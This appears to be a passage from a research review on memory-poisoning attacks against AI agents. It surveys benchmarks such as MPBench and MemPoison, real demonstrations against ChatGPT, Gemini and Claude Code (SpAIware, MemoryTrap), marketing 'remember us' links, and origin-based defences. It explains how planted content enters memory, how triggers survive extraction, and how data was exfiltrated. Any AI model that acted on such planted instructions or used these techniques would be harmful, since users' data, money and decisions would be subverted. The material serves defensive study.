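The web page in the earlier example falsely states that a firm has moved. If the page contains an instruction to remember the new address, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user, the claim enters memory through the explicit-instruction channel. If the page only states the address, the agent may save it under its standing policy as a useful fact about the firm.

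In compaction, an agent shortens a long conversation and keeps the summary. A page that repeats the address several times makes it look important enough to include in that summary. The address can also enter memory through the procedure channel if the agent uses it while completing an order and then saves the steps as its method for future orders.

The attacker needs slightly different knowledge for each channel. To exploit compaction, for example, they must estimate how much text will make the agent summarise while the false claim is still in its context window. Dash and colleagues think an attacker can estimate this from the agent's observable limits.

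### Nine vulnerabilities and six attacks

The paper traces the four channels to nine vulnerabilities. Two apply to language models in general, which don't reliably separate instructions from data and which lose track of a statement's source.

Two more weaknesses are in the prompts that developers write. The policies on what to save to memory are vague, and the compaction instructions don't require the model to treat trusted and untrusted text differently.

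The remaining five concern the software around the model:

- Nothing checks a record between the decision to save it and the save.
- Text from every source shares one context window.
- An outsider can set off compaction by supplying a long text.
- Nothing checks a new procedure before the agent stores it.
- An agent that refines its own procedures treats any step that ran without an error as confirmed, so it may build later versions around a malicious step.

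The count of nine is somewhat arbitrary, since Dash and colleagues say that the missing check on procedures is equivalent to the missing check on other records. The last vulnerability is potentially the most serious because the attack would grow stronger with use. But their experiments don't test it, since each test has only one session in which the agent may save something and one follow-up.

The MPBench benchmark covers six classes of attack. Its 3,240 test cases involve email, web browsing, calendars, files, Slack messages, running code and using saved procedures. In the first session, the agent performs a task that involves the attacker's content. A language model then inspects the agent's memory, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which it finds the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. In a new session, the agent receives a related request. The retrieval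 success rate (RSR) is the share of those successful cases in which the agent's response reflects the attacker's instruction, so it measures retrieval and action together.

Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

| Attack class | What the attacker's content does | OpenClaw ASR | OpenClaw RSR | HERMES ASR | HERMES RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Tells the agent to save something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
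| Conditional command | Tells it to save something once the user gives a common reply, such as agreeing | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction | Repeats a claim so that it survives summarising | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Policy-conformant fact | States a falsehood that looks worth saving | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent | Describes a past success that never happened | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
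| Skill procedure | Adds a step that the agent saves as part of a method | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

The paper's headline figures, an ASR of 50.46% and an RSR of 41.05%, are averages of the results for two very different agents. HERMES saves to memory more freely than OpenClaw and summarises its memory after only 2,200 characters. It loads its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so the false record is present whatever the user asks. OpenClaw retrieves old records only if it searches for them.

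The email, Slack and web browsing tests leave out the step in which the agent finds the attacker's text. The researchers placed the text directly beside the user's request, with a label marking it as untrusted. Skipping that step helps the attacker, but a real email wouldn't carry such a label.

### From a web page to a wrong delivery

The probability that a false record does harm is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous stage succeeded:

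P(harm) = P(read) × P(write, if read) × P(retrieve, if written) × P(act, if retrieved)

Imagine 1,000 firms, each the subject of a web page that gives a false delivery address. The probabilities below are invented.

| Stage | Probability | Firms still affected |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens the page | 30% | 300 |
| It saves the false address | 90% | 270 |
| It retrieves the address for the next order | 40% | 108 |
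| It sends the goods there | 60% | 65 |

An experimenter who showed every assistant the page and then inspected its memory would report a success rate of 90%, but the attacker would receive goods from only 6.5% of the firms. No single stage looks like much of an obstacle, but the injection rate measures only the second one.

Multiplying published averages can also mislead. The product of MPBench's two headline figures is 21%, but multiplying ASR by RSR for each class of attack and then averaging over the classes gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

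The calculation covers only the next order, but the false address may stay in memory for many more. In the example, an assistant that has saved the address has a 24% chance of misdirecting each order. If the orders are independent, there is a 75% chance that it misdirects at least one of five. Someone will then probably notice that the laptops are missing. An attacker who only wants copies of the firm's emails doesn't face this risk, because nothing goes missing.

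A low success rate may be enough for some attackers, because a web page costs almost nothing to publish and any number of agents can read it.

### Storing a memory and acting on it

Pulipaka and colleagues measured the later stages separately for six models. Their attacker hides an instruction in a document that the user gives to the assistant, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code. The instruction comes from a reusable template developed with two language models. One generates a template, the other analyzes why it failed in particular cases, and the search continues until the template works for many documents and false memories.

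The researchers paired documents with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 concerned the user's beliefs and preferences or how the assistant should talk, and 200 concerned actions, such as how to handle files. The table shows how often each model saved the false memory with its own memory tool, and how often it later acted on one that the researchers had placed in its context. For the results in the table, all the later requests were related to the false memory.

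| Model | Conversation: saved | Conversation: acted on | Actions: saved | Actions: acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 42% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 54% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 69% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 83% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 85% | 88.5% | 80% |

A model that readily saves false memories doesn't necessarily act on them. GPT-5.4 saved nearly all of the conversational memories but followed fewer than half. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted mostly at the writing stage. It rarely saved a memory about actions but usually complied when one was in its context.

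Whether the later request was related to the false memory mattered more than which model was used. A separate program selected memories for the model. It retrieved the false memory at least 90% of the time when the request was related to it, and between 3% and 18% of the time when the request was unrelated. Even when a false memory unrelated to the request was in context, models acted on it in at most 17% of cases.

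When requests were related to the planted memory, the complete attack succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational cases and 3.0% to 66.0% of action cases, depending on the model. Its success rate never exceeded 5% with unrelated requests. Pulipaka and colleagues used equal numbers of related and unrelated requests, but they couldn't know how often a real user's requests would be related to a memory an attacker had chosen months earlier.

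The attacker's skill also made a large difference. A simpler attack from earlier work hides the false memory in a fake user review. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved the false memory less than 5% of the time, but DeepSeek V4-Pro saved 79% of the conversational memories even from this attack.

The software around a model also affects how often it saves false memories. GPT-5.5 saved far fewer when the researchers gave it documents and memory tools the way Claude's or Gemini's software does. To check that their simulated assistants resembled real ones, they tried 25 attacks on the public websites for ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 succeeded on each. They had chosen attacks that already worked in simulation, so this result suggests the simulation was realistic but doesn't estimate how often an attack would succeed on those sites.

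### The same false record in five memory systems

Yang and colleagues tested different memory systems with the same agent model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They added malicious text to one tool result in the agent's first task, then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, such as banking or arranging travel. They had a language model rewrite the malicious text for each memory system, using feedback from trial runs.

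Three columns of the table cover the original text, one covers the rewritten text, and the last covers a memory that already held about 50 harmless conversations.

| Memory system | Stored | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Affected, rewritten text | Affected, long history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
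| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

Four of the systems stored the text almost every time, so their injection rates are similar, but they differ at retrieval. Graphiti can store a passage word for word, but its search returns short statements about how things are related, which may omit the malicious part. Yang and colleagues found such an omission in one banking run they examined. Mem0 stored the text less often, probably because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and loses some of the attacker's wording.

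The figures for storage and retrieval count as successes even cases in which only a fragment of the text survived. This may partly explain why so many retrievals had no effect.

The last column isn't directly comparable with the others. Its tasks came from all four of the benchmark's subjects, but the malicious text targeted only one, so many of the later tasks were irrelevant to it. A fairer comparison is between the same mixed tasks with and without the old conversations. Letta retrieved the malicious text in 55.7% of later tasks without them and 7.9% with them. An attack is therefore likely to work better on a newly installed assistant than on one that has been in use for a year.

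An attack that affects few tasks can still affect many runs. When the history was long, the attack on Memora affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but it affected at least one task in 45% of runs because a run could contain dozens of tasks.

An agent that acts on a malicious record may also save an account of what it did, which becomes another malicious record. With the rewritten text, between 37% and 63% of retrievals included something the agent had written or altered after the original attack. Deleting only the original record would leave the others in place.

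The rewritten text often had little immediate effect, so an operator may not notice the attack when it arrives. On Graphiti, the agent followed the text in 4.3% of the sessions in which it arrived and in 9.3% of later tasks. On A-MEM, the figures were 19.4% and 44.0%.

### What selective extraction prevents

Mem0 uses selective extraction, in which a program, usually a language model, picks out what seems worth keeping and rewrites it. The attack paper *MemPoison*, from May 2026, argues that AgentPoison and MINJA succeed mainly against systems that store text unchanged. It compares plain storage with three systems that extract and rewrite, each already holding 2,000 harmless records. These are the attack success rates on an agent for everyday personal tasks.

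| Attack | Plain storage | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, adapted to work through conversation | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

AgentPoison depends on an unusual trigger phrase staying attached to a malicious instruction. An extractor can break that link by discarding the phrase as noise, saving the phrase and the instruction as separate facts, or rewording the phrase so it no longer matches the trigger in a later request. MINJA depends on a chain of false reasoning, and the extractor may keep only parts of it.

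The MemPoison attack avoids these problems by disguising the trigger as the name of a person, place or organisation and joining it to the false claim in one meaningful sentence. Language models tend to keep names unchanged when they summarise. When the attacker placed the same trigger next to the claim without a connecting sentence, the attack on Mem0 never succeeded.

Extraction did not filter out falsehoods. When the false claim was also submitted by itself, with no trigger, the three systems stored it between 87% and 100% of the time. It didn't affect the answers to the test questions, because those questions didn't retrieve it. Selective extraction therefore hinders attackers who need exact wording to survive. It does much less to stop an attacker who only wants the agent to believe that a firm has moved, because the extractor can't check whether the claim is true.

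In a test on HERMES, the attack's success rate varied widely by model when the model also decided what to save. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2.5, 71% with GPT-5.4 and 12% with Claude Opus 4.6. When a separate system did the saving and Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions, it succeeded 88% of the time. The paper attributes the difference to safety training, which it suggests works better on decisions about what to store than on the use of stored records.

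Pulipaka and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those on HERMES. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2% of their false conversational memories with its own memory tool, but a separate memory manager monitoring Claude's conversations saved only 13.6%. The way the attackers delivered their claims may explain the conflict. On HERMES, the attacker typed the claim into the chat as the user's own preference, and memory managers are designed to record what users say about themselves. Pulipaka and colleagues' attacker hid the claim in a document, where a manager may be less likely to look for facts about the user.

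The HERMES paper describes delivery through outside content as a second route, but the attacker in its test used the ordinary chat interface. The test is therefore not evidence about web pages or emails. The later question also had to contain the trigger, so an outsider would need a way to get it into the victim's conversation.

### False claims in pieces, and claims that wait

The other paper named *MemPoison*, from July 2026, is a benchmark of 1,227 cases. In each case, false content enters memory through the user's input, a tool's output or another agent's message. The researchers tested ten models with three kinds of store and compared each agent's later answer with the one it gave without the false content. The store of plain text chunks was the most vulnerable, and the store of separate facts was the most resistant.

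The cases have three levels of difficulty for a defender. The undefended agents gave the attacker's answer in 45.4% of cases where a single record was openly harmful, 51.7% where the attacker had split the claim into several records that each looked harmless, and 76.7% where the record applied only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report.

Dividing a claim makes each piece harder to recognise, but the agent then has to retrieve all the pieces together for the attack to work. In tests with defences that screen records before storage, 38.6% of the divided attacks got into memory and then failed because the agent didn't retrieve the complete set. When the agent did retrieve every piece, the attack usually worked. The attacker also needs several chances to supply content, which is easier for someone who exchanges emails with the victim than for the author of one web page.

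The benchmark tests whether memory causes the wrong answers by removing the malicious records from what the agent retrieved and running the request again. This corrected between 89% and 96% of the corrupted answers, depending on the level.

### False experience

An outsider can also try to plant a false experience instead of a false fact. *MemoryGraft*, a December 2025 paper by Srivastava and He, describes an attack on agents that look up past tasks and copy what worked. The attacker supplies a record of a success that never happened, and the agent may imitate it when a similar task comes up, even without a trigger phrase.

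Torres and colleagues criticize Srivastava and He for testing their own implementation in *MemoryGraft* instead of established memory systems. The MemPoison attack paper criticizes them for assuming that the agent stores every input.

MPBench's false-precedent attack is similar, except that the agent has to judge the record worth saving. OpenClaw saved the false experience in 31.7% of cases and HERMES in 73.3%. OpenClaw later followed 11.7% of the records it had saved, and HERMES followed 35.5%, its lowest rate among the six attacks.

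ExpeL, which stores past attempts at tasks, was the agent least affected by GhostWriter, with rates between 28% and 63% across the four models. Torres and colleagues suggest that it treats a retrieved record as an example rather than an authoritative fact. If so, false experiences would be less effective than false facts, although GhostWriter's emails stated false facts and weren't designed to look like successful past tasks. ExpeL also obeyed the ordinary prompt injection 92% of the time, far more than the other four agents, so it wasn't cautious in general.

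### What the experiments take for granted

All of these studies give the attacker less access than AgentPoison does, but they replace that access with favourable circumstances.

| Study | How the agent comes to read the content | What the user asks later |
|---|---|---|
| Torres and colleagues | It processes every incoming email and invitation | The kind of request the attacker prepared for |
| Dash and colleagues | The task refers to the content, or the researchers place it in the context | A related request |
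| Pulipaka and colleagues | The user supplies the document | Half related requests, half unrelated |
| Yang and colleagues | The content is in a tool result for the first task | A series of ordinary tasks |
| MemPoison attack, HERMES test | The attacker types it into the chat | A question containing the trigger |
| MemPoison benchmark | The researchers feed it to the memory system | A question designed to reveal the effect |

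The assumption that the agent reads the content is most reasonable for email. An assistant that monitors an inbox will process a stranger's message unless a spam filter removes it, and the attacker can choose when to send it. With a document, a user has to decide to open it. An attacker using a web page has the least control, because the agent has to choose that page from all the others it might use.

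The stage of the attack that these studies measure best is whether the agent keeps the content, and the results range from near zero to 100%. The developer sets the memory policy and can change it in an update without the attacker knowing. An attack that relies on one agent's low compaction threshold may stop working if the developer raises it.

The user is likely to give the agent a relevant task later if the attacker picks something routine, such as sending an email or placing an order. This is much less likely for a claim about one client or project, unless the attacker knows what the user is working on. That knowledge gives a contractor or supplier a real advantage over a stranger. Yang and colleagues' tasks are the closest to ordinary use, because the user doesn't deliberately ask about the attacker's subject later, and their success rates per task are among the lowest.

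In the experiments, there is also no one who reads the new record between the attack and the later request. A user looking through the assistant's memory might notice an instruction to copy messages to an unknown address. They would be less likely to question a colleague's new email address or a plausible change to how the firm sends out contracts, particularly among hundreds of true records in the same style. Torres and colleagues' test with politely worded emails suggests how hard such records could be to spot. A GPT model asked to look for prompt injection flagged 85% of the messages that gave orders but only 6% of those that presented the same request as routine news.

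## What has happened in deployed systems?

Laboratory attacks on long-term memory have succeeded anywhere from almost never to every time, but mostly on agents that the researchers had set up themselves. Evidence about systems in real use is scarcer and comes in three grades:

- **Test agent:** researchers attack an agent or a simulation that they set up for the purpose.
- **Shipped product:** researchers attack a product that customers use.
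- **Outside use:** someone who isn't doing research tries the technique on other people.

A demonstration on a shipped product proves that the attack was possible on one version of it, but not that anyone else tried it. Evidence that others used the attack may show only that someone tried it, so the table also gives how far the attack got in each case.

| Case | Grade | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|
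| ChatGPT's memory, from 2024 | Shipped product | ChatGPT sent later conversations to the attacker |
| Gemini's memory | Shipped product | Gemini stored false memories |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, 2026 | Shipped product | It gave insecure advice based on a false memory |
| Simulated travel assistant, 2026 | Test agent | A program with no language model recommended a fake company |
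| Companies' promotional links, 2026 | Outside use | Attempts, with no measured effect |
| Stuxnet, an attack on industrial controllers, 2010 | Outside use | Code that replaced sensor readings, but no learned policy |

### ChatGPT's memory

OpenAI's memory feature lets ChatGPT use a tool to save facts for later chats. Soon after its release, the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested whether content from an outsider could make ChatGPT save a memory. He published the results in May 2024 in *ChatGPT*, on his blog Embrace The Red.

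Rehberger tried to plant memories in ChatGPT through a Google document, an uploaded image and web pages. When he referred to the document in a chat, ChatGPT followed the instructions in it and saved each bullet point as a separate memory. The image also worked. ChatGPT read the web pages but at first refused to save anything. Rehberger got past this a few times, but not reliably. He suspected that the refusal depended on a language model's judgement rather than a fixed rule, because the right wording could overcome it.

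A simple injected instruction could also make ChatGPT delete every memory it had. Deleting memories therefore doesn't always require access to the database.

ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice when it saved something, so an attentive user could have caught the attack. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the problem a security vulnerability. Rehberger reasonably disagreed, because a stranger could change what ChatGPT stored about its user.

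Rehberger then combined false memories with an older weakness, which he had reported in April 2023. An attacker could make ChatGPT load an image from the attacker's server and put the user's words in the image's address, so that requesting the image sent those words to the attacker. In December 2023 OpenAI added a check for unsafe addresses, but only to the web version. The macOS app came out later without an effective check.

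Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, from September 2024, describes an attack on the ChatGPT app that combined memory injection with data theft. The user asked ChatGPT to read an untrusted web page or document, which planted an instruction in memory. Every new conversation then included the instruction, and ChatGPT sent the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker through an image, which could be invisible. Without memory, the leak would have ended with the original conversation.

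OpenAI fixed the app in September 2024, about three months after Rehberger reported the complete attack. The fix stopped the images from carrying data out, so an attacker could no longer read conversations this way. But Embrace The Red states that a website or document could still write to memory. An attacker could therefore still plant a false fact, such as a fake support number, that works without a connection to the attacker's server.

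Rehberger recorded a video of a working attack but did not measure its success rate. His account suggests that the rate would have changed over time, since the text he was using stopped working in July 2024 and he had to find another.

Other researchers later found new ways to attack ChatGPT's memory. By then ChatGPT used a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT had no access to the user's memories. *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, an advisory from the security company Tenable, reports that a web page could bypass this separation by getting SearchGPT to include instructions for ChatGPT in its answer. An attacker could put such instructions in the comments under a popular article and wait for someone to request a summary. OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable published the advisory. Tenable's *HackedGPT* describes seven vulnerabilities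 and attack techniques in ChatGPT, including ways to make an attack persist.

In Radware's *ZombieAgent* demonstration, once a user shared a malicious file, ChatGPT saved instructions that it carried out before answering any later question, leaking sensitive data. Rehberger also planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini, according to OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini's long-term memory*. Google had restricted Gemini's use of sensitive tools while it was reading untrusted emails or documents, but Rehberger bypassed the restriction.

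All of these are demonstrations on shipped products, and they support the assumption that an outsider without write access can get false content into an assistant's memory. In each case, the user still had to bring the attacker's content into a conversation, for example by sharing a file or asking for a summary.

### MemoryTrap

In the attack on Claude Code, the attacker's own program wrote the false memories. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and keeps notes about projects in memory files. The version Cisco tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, where the model treated them as high-authority instructions.

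The attack, which Cisco's researchers named MemoryTrap, starts when a programmer asks Claude Code to set up someone else's project that requires a malicious software package. Claude Code offers to install the missing packages, the programmer approves, and the installation runs the attacker's program. This program makes changes that survive a restart. It overwrites the memory files of every project on the computer, changes a setting so that the attacker's text accompanies every prompt, and turns automatic memory back on if the user has disabled it.

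The researchers first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a particular phrase, and Claude Code followed it each time. They then planted false security rules and asked where to store an API key, a secret that gives a program access to an online service. Claude Code recommended writing the key into the project's source code, where anyone with access to the code can read it, and gave no warning.

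In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt. It also told Cisco that it regards the computer's user as fully trusted. Under this view, programs running under the user's account may change Claude Code's settings and memories, and users are responsible for checking the packages they install.

Anthropic reasonably argues that a program that can rewrite memory files can usually read the user's other files too, so it could steal an API key without persuading Claude Code to give bad advice about one. Tekgul and Marchal raised much the same objection to attacks on a game-playing agent's frame stack. But false memories have some advantages for the attacker. They may remain after the programmer deletes the package, and the bad advice can then weaken projects that never used it. The advice may also look like a mistake by the model.

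The fix gives false memories less authority, however they were planted. It does not stop an installed package from editing the files, and Cisco mentions no change to the setting that adds text to every prompt. Cisco also does not report repeating the test on the repaired version.

The introduction to Help Net Security's interview with one of the researchers, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, presents MemoryTrap as showing how a poisoned memory can spread between users and subagents (helper agents that another agent starts). Cisco's post demonstrates a narrower result, in which false memories persisted across sessions and projects on one computer. It mentions a programmer's teammates only as people the attack might eventually affect.

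### What OWASP's category establishes

In December 2025, OWASP, an open-source community that publishes lists of important software risks, included memory poisoning in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications under the category ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. According to Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, ASI06 covers false content in an agent's memory, its context window and the document collections it searches, so the category is broader than long-term memory.

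OWASP (2025) reports that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and organisations contributed to the list, and that a board with members from bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute and NIST, the US standards agency, reviewed it. The listing is good evidence that many specialists consider memory poisoning a serious risk that is distinct enough to need its own defences. It also gives companies a common name to use when recording incidents.

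*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the launch post by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), says that the ten risks "are not theoretical" and gives an example for most of them. The example for ASI06 is a "Gemini Memory Attack", which appears to be Rehberger's demonstration. If so, it shows that a researcher could attack a shipped product. The post cannot show how often such attacks happen, because it gives no number of incidents or victims, and a rare risk could be on such a list because experts expect it to cause severe harm.

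MemoryTrap is a later example. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls it a very real instance of the risk that ASI06 describes. But the post's author co-leads the ASI06 entry and worked on MemoryTrap at Cisco, so the post is not independent confirmation.

### Forcepoint's travel assistant

Security companies also publish examples that involve no product. Press coverage in August 2026 made one from Forcepoint widely known. In it, a web page about travel disruption contains hidden text naming a fake company as the official provider of emergency bookings. An assistant reads the page and saves the claim. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake company.

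In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan presents this as a hypothetical scenario and simulates it with a short program. He accurately calls the example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". The program contains no language model and saves whatever follows certain fixed phrases. The test page contains those phrases, so the false claim is certain to be saved.

The program is also certain to retrieve the false memories. It treats a memory as relevant if either the memory or the user's question contains a word from a short list, such as "travel". The false memories all contain "travel", so the program would retrieve them even if the user asked about laptops.

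This simulation is among the weakest evidence in the test-agent grade. It makes the idea easy to understand, but saving and retrieval, the two stages that decide whether a real attack works, cannot fail in it. The press coverage was less careful than Faizan. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* described the simulation in a headline as new research showing that memory poisoning can dupe agents, and called this "a huge security risk". TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* added that researchers had already demonstrated the technique on ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Those demonstrations are better evidence than the simulation that prompted the article.

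### Companies that want assistants to remember them

The clearest evidence that these attacks are used outside research comes from advertising. Many AI assistants accept links that open a new chat with text already in the input box. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were using such links to ask assistants to remember them, and called the practice "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

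The link is usually attached to a button labelled "Summarize with AI". When a visitor clicks it, the assistant receives a request to summarise the page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some versions add several lines of marketing copy. Free software and website plug-ins generate the buttons, so a company needs no technical skill to use them.

Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic over 60 days. They identified 50 distinct prompts (the report's summary says "over 50") from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products.

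These numbers are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not say how many links its researchers examined, how many people clicked one, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any assistant later recommended a company because of it. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours previously reported in its own assistant, Copilot, no longer worked.

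The report gives two examples of an effect, but neither involves a real victim. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a supplier on a poisoned assistant's advice. Microsoft made up both the story and the supplier's name. In the other, someone clicks a website's button, and the assistant's list of saved memories then includes the site as a trusted source. This website is also fictional, so the example demonstrates the effect on a product but does not document outside use.

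Microsoft says the variety of cases suggests that the technique is "already widespread". The evidence for this is modest. Finding 31 companies that use it shows that it isn't limited to one marketer, but the share of companies that use it can't be estimated without knowing how many links were reviewed. The true number could also be larger than the sample suggests, because the sample would miss any button that nobody sent by email.

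The search method may also have missed some attempts. Microsoft reports that every prompt it found contained an instruction such as "remember". It advises other security teams to search for links containing such words. If its own researchers searched this way, they would have missed any prompts that avoided those words.

Even so, the report is relevant to the dispute over what access an attacker can realistically get. Torres and colleagues objected to MINJA partly because its attacker would need the user's login to talk to a personal assistant. If the user clicks a link that fills in the input box, however, an outsider can send one message in the user's own chat. The assistant receives the instruction as if the user had typed it, which makes it harder to recognise as an attack than text in a web page or a tool's output. MINJA itself would still be difficult to carry out this way because it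 needs a long series of requests, while a simple false claim needs only one.

### Are criminals using it?

As late as November 2026, there was little sign that attackers were using memory poisoning broadly. *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reports the view of David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, that attackers do not yet use it broadly and that mainly researchers have demonstrated it. Microsoft's findings are compatible with this view, since the companies in its report wanted publicity and did not break into anything.

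Kasabji's view is one specialist's judgement rather than a count of cases. Investigators could also be missing cases, because a user who gets bad advice weeks after opening a malicious page will probably blame the model. The absence of reported crimes is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a crime like ransomware, whose victims know at once that something has happened.

It doesn't follow that hidden attacks are common. Criminals may simply have easier options, such as an ordinary prompt injection that steals data immediately.

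### Stuxnet and stored sensor readings

The cases so far all involve text. For stored sensor readings, the closest case to the attacks on game-playing agents is Stuxnet, malicious software that predates all of those attacks. Researchers discovered it in 2010, and it was built to sabotage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It infected the Windows computers that engineers used to program the plant's Siemens controllers, and from there it placed its own code on the controllers.

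The controllers that Stuxnet attacked regularly copy their sensors' readings into an area of memory, where the control program reads them. Ralph Langner, an industrial security specialist, analysed Stuxnet's code and found that one part of it recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves to raise the pressure in the centrifuges. The plant's own control program kept running, but both it and the operators' screens received the recorded values.

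The security company Symantec analysed an early version of Stuxnet that contained the replay attack and could not tell whether it had succeeded. Later versions relied on changing the centrifuges' speed instead.

Someone outside research built and released Stuxnet, which rewrote a controller's stored readings. This weakens the general claim that write access is too strong an assumption in realistic settings. But Stuxnet is poor evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do, because most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel, and whoever wrote it had detailed knowledge of one particular plant.

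Stuxnet is also not evidence that anyone has attacked a learned policy. Engineers had written the control program by hand, so there were no network weights to study and no gradient to compute. Stuxnet replaced the readings completely with genuine ones recorded earlier, rather than making small changes within a perturbation budget.

Stuxnet partly supports Tekgul and Marchal's argument that an attacker with this much access doesn't need subtle perturbations. Its code could operate the valves directly, so it didn't need to trick the control program into doing so. But it still falsified the readings to keep the program and the operators from reacting to the damage.

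Tekgul and Marchal also thought that replacing whole video frames would be too easy to notice, but how noticeable it is depends on what the sensors normally show. A Pong screen that repeated the same few seconds would look wrong almost immediately, while a recording of constant pressure looks normal in a plant where the pressure is supposed to stay constant. A neural network that took its readings from the same area of memory would have received the same false values, and an attacker could have supplied them without knowing anything about the network.

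## Which attackers do the defences stop?

A defence of an agent's memory works only against the kind of attacker its designer had in mind. In the Pong tests, agents trained to withstand altered frames kept a perfect score at ε = 0.01 and lost almost every point at 0.02. The limits of long-term memory defences are easier to miss because there is no ε to mark them. Some of these defences assume that the attacker can't disguise where a record came from, and others assume that the attacker can plant only a few records.

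### Authority that depends on origin

Many defences judge whether a record looks malicious. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that this can't work reliably because an attacker can change how a record looks. The agent may summarise a malicious web page, so that the note reads like its own. A trusted tool may return text that the attacker wrote. The attacker can also plant the same claim in several places to make it look confirmed. Louck calls all three laundering.

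Louck's system, TMA-NM, uses the channel a record arrived on to determine what the record may do. A monitor, a program outside the language model, labels each record when the agent saves it.

| Origin of the record | Authority |
|---|---|
| The user, or a trusted tool | May authorise an action |
| The agent's own notes | May inform the agent |
| Web pages, emails and other outside content | None |

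Anything the agent derives from outside content also has no authority, however it is worded. The agent can still retrieve such a record and mention it in an answer with its source, but the agent can't rely on the record alone to decide whom to pay, where to send data or which setting to change.

### A false payment instruction

Suppose a firm's assistant pays its suppliers, and a stranger emails to say that one of them, Acme, has changed banks.

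1. The email arrives through an untrusted channel, so the monitor gives it no authority.
2. The assistant saves a note in its own words with the new account number. The note inherits the email's origin and has no authority either.
3. Three weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to pay Acme's invoice. The assistant retrieves the note and proposes a payment to the new account.
4. The monitor finds that the account number came from an untrusted record. It checks whether two independent trusted sources confirm the number, such as the firm's supplier register and the bank. The register still has the old one.
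5. The monitor asks the employee to approve the payment. An approval covers only this account and this amount, and works once. Without it, the monitor blocks the payment.

Sending ten more emails with the same claim would make no difference, and neither would adding "confirmed by the bank" to them. If Acme really had changed banks, the payment would go through once the register and the bank both had the new number.

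The weak point is the employee, who may believe the email and approve the payment. They might also ask the assistant for Acme's account number, receive the false one, and type it into a new request, which would give the number the user's authority. Louck's guarantee does not cover misleading answers, which remained common under every defence tested, including TMA-NM.

### What the proof covers

Louck used a model checker, a program that examines every state a simplified system can reach. It checked whether a record of untrusted origin could ever cause a consequential action without two independent trusted sources confirming the record or the user approving that action.

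The result assumes that the attacker can't forge origin labels or the user's approval. It also assumes that every trusted channel is authenticated, so the labels are correct when the monitor assigns them, and that the two confirming sources are independent, with separate administrators and no shared source of data.

The simplified system had three memory slots and at most two sessions. The checker found 3,270 reachable states, none of which broke the rule. When Louck turned off origin labelling, or let the decision depend on a record's content, the checker found a way to break the rule. A second check supports extending the result to any number of records and sessions, but part of that argument was done by hand.

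The monitor tests the same condition that Louck wanted to prove, so the proof is less surprising than it may sound. The checker confirms that no other step in the model, such as paraphrasing a record, gets around the test. It can't confirm that the labels in a real company are correct.

Authentication also shows only which system sent the data. If suppliers can edit their own bank details in the firm's register, someone with a supplier's stolen password can enter a false account number there, and the agent will receive it through an authenticated channel. TMA-NM treats a tool's output as untrusted if the agent gave the tool untrusted input, but this edit never passes through the agent.

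### When a trusted source is compromised

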